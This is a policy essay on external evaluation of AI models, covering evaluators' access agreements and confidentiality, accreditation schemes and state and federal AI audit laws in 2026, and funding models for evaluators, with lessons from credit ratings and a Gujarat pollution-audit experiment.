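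A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. To avoid leaving a gap in liability, Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create "targeted" safe harbours that protect only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. Without that condition, a criminal caught extracting weapon instructions could claim to have been testing the safeguards.

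An authority needs a written agreement that names the accounts it will use, the kinds of harmful prompt it may send and the staff who may send them. Without one, automatic abuse detection could close its account after the first hundred prompts, even if the company had promised not to sue. The agreement should also stop the company from keeping the test questions. Brundage and colleagues say companies should commit not to view, retain or train on test material without the auditor's consent.

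Agreements on evaluators' access already exist. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology have tested the company's models with and without safeguards, and that OpenAI has offered "zero-data retention" where needed. OpenAI also pays assessors who want payment, but the payment never depends on the result.

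In return for that access, testers gave OpenAI control over what they published. OpenAI printed excerpts from its contracts, one of which required testers to submit any publication for written approval. The definition of confidential information included the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement. Under that wording, a tester would have needed OpenAI's consent to tell readers how little it had been allowed to see. Results from unreleased versions of a model were also confidential, so a dangerous fault in a version that was never released could stay secret.

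A questionnaire for AI companies from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, lists several other arrangements. An evaluator might publish without the company's approval once the model is released, or publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. The company might instead promise to include the evaluator's full, unedited report in its own documentation.

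Letting a company review a report before publication is reasonable if the review is short and the company can only correct errors and remove real secrets. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have this review, and they want the record to include the company's objections. An authority should also ask for an end date on every redaction. One OpenAI contract excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. An authority that keeps its records for a decade could restore the missing evidence when the redactions end, and researchers could then check how good its judgments had been.

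### Secrets on both sides

The companies' worries about security are reasonable. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with access to a model's word probabilities can work out facts about its size and design, and that an evaluator who has details of the safety filters knows how to get past them. Someone who tests models for several companies could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

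Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May METR (2026) caught attackers probing its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model with an evaluator would want to know about such incidents.

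Other industries have ways of handling this. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and logs of every file a visitor opens. In company mergers, a "clean team" sees the confidential papers but takes no part in decisions where having seen them would create a conflict of interest. Export controls may also bar foreign staff from seeing certain information, whatever the company prefers.

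Working on company laptops and in company offices protects the company's secrets but puts the evaluator's at risk, because the developer might be able to record secret test questions run on its machines. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from watching. Until those are common, an authority should keep secret testing separate from its work on company equipment. Its embedded staff could read logs and documents on that equipment, while colleagues elsewhere ran the secret test through an account with no data retention or in an encrypted enclave like the one in the Gemini pilot.

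Evaluators worry most about depending on the company they assess. If the company chooses who comes in, what they see and whether they return, an evaluator has a reason to be lenient even when nobody asks it to be. Transluce can take a dispute about access to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This is better than relying on a single contact, but the committee is still part of the organisation being assessed. Brundage and colleagues prefer independent mediation.

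### When a company can withdraw access

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. For a standing authority, how long the evaluators stay embedded matters just as much. With a new model released about every two months, a six-week pilot could end before the next release, and a four-month pilot would cover about two releases.

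An authority should therefore keep its main published series independent of embedded access. It can base the series on the public product, which it can buy on the same terms as any customer, and add findings from logs, internals or staff when it has them. Readers could then still compare this year's result with last year's if the embedded access ended. For models with downloadable weights, the authority can keep its own copy, so nobody can revoke its access to the internals.

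Even a customer account depends on the company's terms, so the authority needs a contract that lasts longer than one test. The contract could require the company to give several months' notice before ending access, and allow the authority to publish the reason. A legal duty to give evaluators access would be stronger still, because without one a company can decline to sign the contract.

The authority can discourage companies from refusing access, though. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without a good reason, as the rules of financial auditing allow. This would be unfair to a company with sound reasons if taken too far, so they also want arbitration.

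With a prevalence estimate, an authority can apply the principle without accusing anyone of hiding something. In the earlier example, the pharmacy chatbot's failure rate ranged from 0.4 to 8 percent, depending on the subject. If the pharmacy refused to say how often customers asked about each subject, the authority could say only that the overall rate was somewhere in that range, even before allowing for chance. It could publish the range and explain why it was so wide. If the pharmacy then disclosed those four frequencies, the authority could replace the range with the much better figure of 1.1 percent.

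## Who would be qualified to serve as an evaluation authority

OpenAI chose the four organisations that assess its models from inside, and no outside body had to confirm that they were competent or independent. A village pharmacy, unlike a large hospital, could not investigate an evaluator before relying on its results. Buyers in other industries rely on credentials instead. A written standard defines competence and independence, an accreditor checks evaluators against it, and governments or customers trust the evaluators that pass.

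### Electrical testing laboratories

UL, which McGregor and Hostetler took as their model, is part of a chain like this. American employers may use many kinds of electrical equipment only if a recognised laboratory has certified it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, decides which laboratories to recognise, and UL Solutions is one of about twenty it has recognised.

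A laboratory has to show OSHA that it has suitable equipment, trained staff and quality controls, that it inspects factories after certifying their products, and that it handles complaints fairly. It must also be completely independent of the companies that make or sell the equipment and of the employers who use it. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for named test standards, so one that is approved for power tools can't certify laboratory ovens without applying to OSHA first. Recognition lasts five years, during which OSHA audits the laboratories and can revoke the recognition of any that no longer qualify.

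Most of this would suit an evaluation authority for pharmacy chatbots, but the authority would lack comparable test standards. A laboratory checks a power adapter for faults such as overheating against published limits, and a second laboratory should get almost the same reading. Nobody has published an equivalent method for measuring how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose. The authority also has to keep its questions secret, so a second evaluator couldn't simply repeat the test.

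### What the ISO standards check

Accreditors in most countries use standards from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. The accreditors have to meet a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011, and they review one another's work. Four of the standards they apply could matter for AI:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | What the accreditor checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Staff, equipment, validity of methods, stated uncertainty, impartiality | Whether the product is safe enough |
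| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | The person who decides did not do the testing, and the certifier does not design, sell or advise on the product | Whether the requirements for the mark are any good |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditors' competence, and no consultancy for the client in the past two years | The client's products |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | The same, plus knowledge of AI | How the client's AI systems behave |

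An AI management system is a company's set of policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. ISO/IEC 42001 describes what it should contain. A pharmacy could earn a certificate by assigning someone to assess its chatbot's risks, recording the results and reviewing them every year, even if the chatbot got 6 percent of questions about children's doses wrong.

A certifier can approve a company's procedures while its product is dangerous, as in the notorious case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system, but the company was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which French inspectors discovered in 2010. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the implants themselves, though they did have to act on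 signs of a problem.

An evaluation authority would do well to seek accreditation as a testing laboratory. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that develops its own method to show that the method measures what it is supposed to, so the authority would have to justify its choice of questions and its AI judge to outside assessors. But the standard doesn't guarantee independence, because a laboratory that belongs to a manufacturer can be accredited if it manages the risk of bias. OSHA's rule is safer because it bans such ties between laboratories and manufacturers outright.

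Accredited laboratories also compare their results where they can, and an accreditor could adapt this practice to secret tests. It could build a chatbot that gives a wrong dose in 2 percent of its answers, and ask each evaluator to estimate the rate using its own questions. An evaluator who asked 1,000 questions should report between about 1.1 and 2.9 percent in 19 cases out of 20. One who reported 0.3 percent would probably have a judge that misses failures. The accreditor would learn this without reading the secret questions. But planted errors are easier to find than a real fault that appears only with unusual wording, so passing would show little more than basic competence.

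### Proposals for AI evaluators

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh complain that AI safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they chose. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse, funded partly by industry fees. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and decide which firm audits which developer.

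Who chooses the evaluator matters even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose there are four evaluators, and each has a 20 percent chance of passing an unsafe chatbot because of weaknesses in its test. If the clearinghouse picks one, the chatbot has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer can try all four and publish the best result, the chance rises to about 59 percent, as long as the four tests have different weaknesses.

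A developer can't shop around for a favorable result if an evaluation authority tests its product and publishes the findings regardless. But if buyers rely on a single authority, nobody else may be able to notice its mistakes. A clearinghouse could help by occasionally assigning a second evaluator to repeat part of the work.

Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors under federal oversight partly because they expect two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse that assigned the auditors would also be a federal body, so an administration that wanted better results for a favoured company could pressure it.

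Under the model of independent verification organisations, a government sets safety goals and approves private bodies to check whether products meet them. Fathom, the model's main advocate, argues for it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. It wants "real evaluation, not a transparency audit", which would make these organisations similar to evaluation authorities. But the developer normally hires the organisation, and a developer with several to choose from has a reason to prefer the most lenient. This could happen even under Kalkar and colleagues' rule that the people who write a standard should not also test against it.

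A third model comes from financial auditing. After the collapse of Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards and inspects the firms' work, every year for the largest ones. It can bar a firm that breaks the rules. David Manheim and colleagues proposed an audit standards board for AI in 2024, arguing that a permanent body could keep revising audit methods, whereas a growing set of fixed standards would be inconsistent and soon out of date. Companies still choose their own auditors under a board of this kind.

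The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the least demanding requirements for evaluators. Developers who sign it promise to use outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer judges whether evaluators meet these criteria, and may go without them if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty. A developer could therefore interpret the criteria loosely to hire a friendly evaluator, or strictly to avoid hiring anyone.

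| Model | Who accredits | What they check | Who picks the evaluator | How an evaluator loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Minimum standards for auditing firms | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse could withdraw accreditation |
| Verification organisations | A state or federal agency | Ability to verify products against official goals | Usually the developer | The agency could withdraw its approval |
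| Audit standards board | The board | Whether auditors follow its standards | The company under audit | The board could bar the firm |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody | The developer looks at expertise, security and confidentiality | The developer | It has no formal status to lose |

Under the EU's AI Act, "notified bodies" assess some high-risk systems before sale. National authorities designate these bodies and can suspend or withdraw the designation. Many other high-risk systems need only the developer's own assessment.

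### Illinois and the other states

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue over $500 million in the previous year. A company that builds pharmacy chatbots on someone else's model would normally be exempt.

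The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer has to show the auditor unredacted documents, although it may forbid copying or insist that the auditor read them on its premises. The report has to name the people who took part and explain their methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor has to sign it. Most of the reports in Staufer and colleagues' survey left out these details.

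The audit covers company procedure, specifically whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own published framework. The auditor does not have to test any models. A developer that wrote a weak framework and followed it could get a good report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification, which is fair, but the auditor mostly verifies the company's account of itself. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would both verify a developer's claims and evaluate its systems.

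The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In accounting, that phrase refers to a specific set of rules, but AI safety has none. Nor does the law name anyone to accredit auditors, so the developer makes the first judgment about who is competent. Nobody licenses the work, but METR has already reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments with access to unpublished material. A newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), therefore goes a little far in objecting that the law "describes a profession that does not exist".

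State officials may struggle to judge the auditors' work. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer sends officials a redacted copy and publishes that copy with a summary. If the developer removed the evidence for a favourable finding, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence in October, officials might be unable to tell whether the auditor had been careful or had tried to please the developer.

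California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are otherwise similar to the Illinois law, but neither requires an audit. Three states have done more to decide who should be allowed to evaluate AI:

- Virginia ordered a study of licensing verification organisations. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned.
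- Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot. Fathom explains that the state sets the safety goals, independent experts check products against them, and companies that take part earn a mark of trust in the market.
- California passed two laws. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

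California's register could affect an evaluation authority soonest. An authority that tested chatbots from an ordinary customer account might not consider itself an auditor, but it would need to find out whether the state did. Buyers can use a register to see who is in business, and the state can remove someone from it. But registration, unlike accreditation, shows little about competence unless the state checks applicants against a demanding standard.

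### Federal bills and the White House accord

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June, would have the federal government license and oversee the verification organisations that large developers hire for their audits, according to DLA Piper. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three later proposals that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and government evaluations of frontier models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

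Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Having no licence requirement would suit a company that wants to choose its evaluators, but also small non-profits that might struggle to get a licence.

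The main current federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone. The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

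On 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines with the government's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes their promise to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year. Their minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors are supposed to audit, are not due until 31 January 2027, after the auditors have been hired. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the audits have no deadline for completion.

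Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a larger gap. The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding evaluator and another the firm that designed its controls, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit from a rule that required accreditation. Her objection is still sound, and the OSHA rule shows that a government can ban such ties in a sentence or two.

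She also distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. An accounting firm might do an excellent Illinois audit but be unable to build a test of chatbots' medical advice. The reverse could be true of a small team of machine-learning researchers. An accreditor should therefore approve each body only for particular kinds of work, as OSHA does.

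### Public or private evaluators

Governments could also do the testing themselves. A comparison of nine auditing regimes in other industries found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry. High risk, sensitive information, and claims that are expensive to verify all favour a public body, and leading AI models meet all three conditions. The comparison therefore recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests that look inside a model. Private auditors under public oversight could review companies' governance and security and run tests that need only a model's answers.

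By that reasoning, a private authority could test pharmacy chatbots, but a public one should test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The public body would have to be large, perhaps with hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States, as regulators of nuclear safety and medicines have. The analogy has limits because a reactor design can stay in use for decades, while a leading AI model is often replaced within months. A public evaluator that took a year to hire a specialist could miss half a dozen releases.

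OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* supports the case for government testing of the most serious risks. The federal government has classified intelligence, experts in chemical, biological and nuclear defence, and secure computers, none of which a private company can reproduce. In June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that lets the government examine advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarks.

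Classified tests are hard to steal, but they are little help to a buyer who never sees the results. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government kept private even the framework it agreed with AI companies in August. Government evaluators can be more open, as the UK's AISI is when it publishes detailed results, including mistakes in its own setup. Publication distinguishes an evaluation authority from an ordinary safety inspectorate, so an authority run by a government would need a legal duty to publish, with narrow exceptions.

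Governments have conflicts of interest too. A ministry may be a large customer of the company it tests, or may want its country's developers to stay ahead of those in a rival country. Appointing the head of the authority for a fixed term and having an outside accreditor check its laboratory work would help with both conflicts.

### Accrediting now or waiting

An accreditor needs standards to check evaluators against, but the science of evaluation is immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend are still very difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If an accreditor approved today's methods, evaluators might have to keep using them after they stopped working. For example, a five-year accreditation that required evaluators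 to use AISI's Zero Energy range would have been obsolete on the first day of testing.

A weak official scheme can also make matters worse by giving companies credibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that such a scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

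Early rules tend to favour whoever is already established. For many products, OSHA's rules once accepted only two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. The agency opened the system to any qualified laboratory in 1988, after the testing firm MET Laboratories went to court. The same could happen in AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that assessors should need strong internal security and a track record in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Both requirements are sensible, but a new organisation can't build a track record on unreleased models until a developer gives it access, so developers would in effect decide who could qualify later.

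Qualified people are also scarce. *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of an earlier report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, called for more training because demand for such experts far exceeded supply. High entry requirements would at first leave even fewer evaluators, who could charge more and take longer.

Waiting to set criteria also carries risks, because six of the companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31. Without criteria, each can choose an evaluator that depends on its goodwill, and that temporary arrangement may become the norm.

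The Transparency Coalition relies partly on reputation, noting that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But investors had already lost their money by then, and neither Arthur Andersen's license nor its famous name had kept its work honest. Congress responded by adding regular inspections of audit firms, which suggests that an AI accreditor should put at least as much effort into checking finished work as into admitting applicants.

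Making evaluators legally liable for false assurance would give them another reason to be careful, but it could limit what they are willing to say. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* records one commenter's view that, under such liability, audits should come as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. For example, an auditor can safely say whether a company published its framework. An estimate that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.07 to 0.47 percent of cases is far more useful, but much easier to attack in court. A liability rule would need to protect evaluators who stated their uncertainty honestly and followed their published method.

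The two sides are arguing partly about different things. Rules on independence don't depend on the state of the science, so there is little reason to wait for better tests before adopting them. A legislature could already forbid evaluators to own shares in a developer, accept payment that depends on the result, or assess controls they helped to design. Illinois has enacted the first two of these rules.

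The danger of locking in weak methods comes from rules on competence. For those, NTIA offers a reasonable interim approach in which evaluators should follow agreed standards where they exist and otherwise disclose their methods, so that others can assess the evaluators. An accreditor could also grant short approvals, perhaps for one year and one named test, and renew them only if the evaluator did well in a trial on systems with planted faults. Newcomers could prove themselves in the same trial without a developer's permission. Evaluators could change their methods between trials as long as their results were correct.

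### Losing accreditation

An evaluation authority that lost its status would leave behind years of published assessments and a store of secret questions. The reason it lost its status should determine what happens to the assessments. If it had kept poor laboratory records since June, results from before June could stand. If a developer had been paying one of its managers, every result for that developer would need checking, along with any ranking that included the developer's products.

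The accreditor should settle in advance who takes over the tests if an authority is disgraced. The successor would need the old questions, the stored answers and each system's settings to continue the series, and it could rerun a sample to find out which past results to trust. Without such an agreement, the disgraced authority might sell the questions to a developer or delete them, and the successor would have to start the record again.

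## Who would pay

An authority that runs out of money causes the same problems as one that loses its accreditation. Here is what a small authority might spend in a year testing 20 pharmacy chatbots, each with six new versions. The prices are invented, but they show which costs matter.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 8 people at $180,000 each, including overheads | $1,440,000 |
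| New questions | 2,000 at $60 each, including a second pharmacist's check | $120,000 |
| Human review | 300 answers in each of 120 assessments, at $3 an answer | $108,000 |
| Computing | $100 for each of those assessments | $12,000 |
| Retesting old versions | 30 assessments at $1,000 each | $30,000 |
| Total | | $1,710,000 |

Each additional assessment costs this authority only $1,000, much as IQT Labs expected. But the average cost is $11,400, because the authority spends the same on staff and questions no matter how many chatbots it tests. If half the companies dropped out, it would save only $60,000.

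Nobody has much reason to pay for the retests. A developer loses interest in a version it no longer sells, even if the authority still needs it for comparison.

AI agents would change the proportions. One agent cost $240,000 a year in computing in the earlier example, so 20 would cost $4.8 million a year, nearly three times the whole budget above.

Few evaluators publish figures like these, but Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks, lists the larger donations it has received in *Funders*. They include $70,000 in March 2025 solely to improve FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark, and $600,000 in July 2026 for computing, which would pay for two and a half of those agents for a year.

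### Why free results are hard to fund

Suppose 5,000 pharmacies would each gain $1,000 a year from knowing which chatbot is safest. The results would be worth $5 million a year to them in total, and splitting the cost equally would come to $342 each. But a pharmacy that pays nothing can read the same results, and its own $342 would hardly affect whether the authority survives. If most pharmacies reason this way, the authority closes, although each of them would have been better off if they had all paid. Parents also benefit from the results, but nobody would think of charging them.

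The authority could sell subscriptions instead. Subscribers want accurate results, so this funding would give the authority less reason to skew them than many other sources would. But parents, and pharmacies that can't afford a subscription, wouldn't see the results. A subscriber could also tell people who haven't paid which chatbot came first.

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, sold manuals of their ratings to investors by subscription until the early 1970s, when they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. The economist Lawrence White has suggested that photocopiers were one reason, since investors could copy a friend's manual.

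A few large buyers could get round the problem. A national health service that uses chatbots in thousands of clinics might be willing to pay the whole $1.7 million itself, and could publish the results. But it would probably want the test to focus on its own patients' questions, and a spending cut could end the arrangement within a year.

### When the tested company pays

In McGregor and Hostetler's parable of the résumé screeners, the winning firm pays its auditor "a nominal premium on their normal audit price" to become the authority for the whole market. If the audit cost $450,000, a 10 percent premium would be $45,000. The pharmacy authority would need 38 such premiums every year. McGregor and Hostetler don't explain who would pay for the upkeep, though rival firms would presumably buy tests of their own products.

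Developers have the money to pay for evaluations directly, and a company that needs a result to win customers will pay promptly. But the company controls the terms, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, and can hire a different evaluator next time. It may also stop paying in a bad year, and a company whose last result was poor has the most reason to stop.

A developer may pay its evaluator more for other services than for the test itself. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, had OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also ranking their models. The paper suggests that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and keep their evaluation work separate from their sales to developers. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) went further and said that an organisation that provides services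 to a developer shouldn't later audit it. That rule is safer, because disclosing a financial incentive doesn't remove it.

A paying company may also want access to the test. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath and received most of the problems with their solutions. An evaluation authority has to prevent such access. Epoch AI now promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners, and aims to charge at least what industry consultants do, so that its donors don't subsidise the companies.

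Research on credit ratings suggests that who pays for an assessment can affect its result. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds in the 1970s. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those with larger expected fees.

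Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues cite two more studies in their paper on pollution audits, discussed below. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans resold to investors. The team that monitored the ratings afterwards was more accurate than the business-minded team that issued them, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades. None of these studies was a randomised experiment, but they all suggest that an agency's business interests affect its ratings.

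### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, and they chose about half at random for four changes:

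- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, which was enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

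The other plants went on hiring their own auditors, and near the end of the experiment the colleges checked a sample of those plants too. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of the plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. These plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, well below the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

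Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings, and reported pollution rose. Among auditors who worked under both systems, readings were 0.13 standard deviations higher at plants under the new one. For one measure of organic matter in waste water, that is a difference of about 27 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit is 30. Because the same auditors reported differently depending on who hired and checked them, better auditors volunteering can't explain the improvement.

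About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions themselves and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with assigned auditors than in the comparison group. The decrease was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

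The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show what central payment would do alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that central payment alone would do much. A plant that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one, and an auditor whom nobody checked could take the higher fee without doing a better audit. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus began, so the bonus probably helped.

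They estimate an extra cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call both figures tentative. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment of auditors from 2015.

The central pool held money that the researchers had raised for the study. The experiment shows that auditors were more honest when the plants didn't pay them. It doesn't show whether the plants would have paid into the pool, which matters to anyone hoping to copy the scheme.

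### From smokestacks to chatbots

Miles Brundage, who heads the evaluation institute AVERI, has suggested a similar rule for AI: "auditees can pay but not select" (Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026)). The Gujarat results may not carry over, because AI companies differ from factories in three relevant ways.

An AI evaluator would have far fewer possible clients than an auditor in Gujarat, who could annoy one textile plant and still have hundreds of others to work for. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so an evaluator that fell out with one of them could lose a sixth of its market. Random assignment would still stop a company from choosing a lenient evaluator, but the same people would keep dealing with each other. If four evaluators shared the work and the assignments changed every year, each would return to a given company about once every four years.

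Short assignments would also waste money if an evaluator needed months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. They add that auditors have more reputation to lose in a market with few firms. But they also say American experience shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

Evaluators may also depend on the companies for computing. METR accepts no money from AI companies, and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens", the units of text by which companies charge for using their models. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has listed free model access among its conflicting incentives. Mint Research reports that AVERI refuses the companies' cash and took no pay for its Gemini pilot, but accepts credits from six developers, including Google DeepMind. A developer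 can withdraw credits without announcing it, which might force a small non-profit to abandon its largest experiments.

A central pool could pay the ordinary price for computing, as one did for laboratory work in Gujarat. Computing would cost the pharmacy authority about $15,000 a year, too little to justify accepting it as a favour. For an authority that evaluates agents, computing could take up most of the budget, so a pool that covered only salaries would leave evaluators nearly as dependent as before.

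Checking the evaluators is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. The colleges there took the same kind of sample from the same pipe, but a second AI evaluator would have its own secret questions, and the chatbot might have changed in the ten days since the first test. The second evaluator could re-mark a random fifth of the stored answers, which would catch careless or dishonest marking but not the omission of difficult questions.

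A bonus for accuracy could do harm if it rewarded evaluators for agreeing with the checker. The safest course for evaluators would be to copy the checker's methods, and one that correctly reported a hazard everyone else had missed might lose money. The bonus should therefore depend on how well evaluators find faults that an accreditor plants in trials.

### Pooling the companies' money

MLCommons already collects dues from many member companies, including Google and Microsoft, whose models it has graded. A member pays the same dues whether its model earns a Poor or a Very Good, so no single grade brings in money. Members can still influence which hazards the test covers and how strict the grades are, and they share an interest in a test that most of them pass. If ten members paid equal dues and two left in a recession, the test would lose a fifth of its income but cost almost as much to maintain.

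Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan for the Federation of American Scientists would raise money through an opt-in industry fee and have a federal clearinghouse assign the auditors. The plan resembles the Gujarat arrangement, except that companies could stay out. Those with the worst products have the most reason to stay out, and each departure raises the cost for the rest. If ten companies split a $2 million bill equally and four leave, each remaining company's share rises from $200,000 to about $333,000.

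Companies would therefore need something in return for joining. Fathom, which promotes a similar opt-in model, offers "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. That may be enough for a company selling to hospitals, but it is less likely to be enough for one whose free chatbot already has millions of users. Even in Gujarat, where the law required the audits and the regulator could close a plant that didn't submit one, about 30 percent of the plants in the sample filed no report in a given year.

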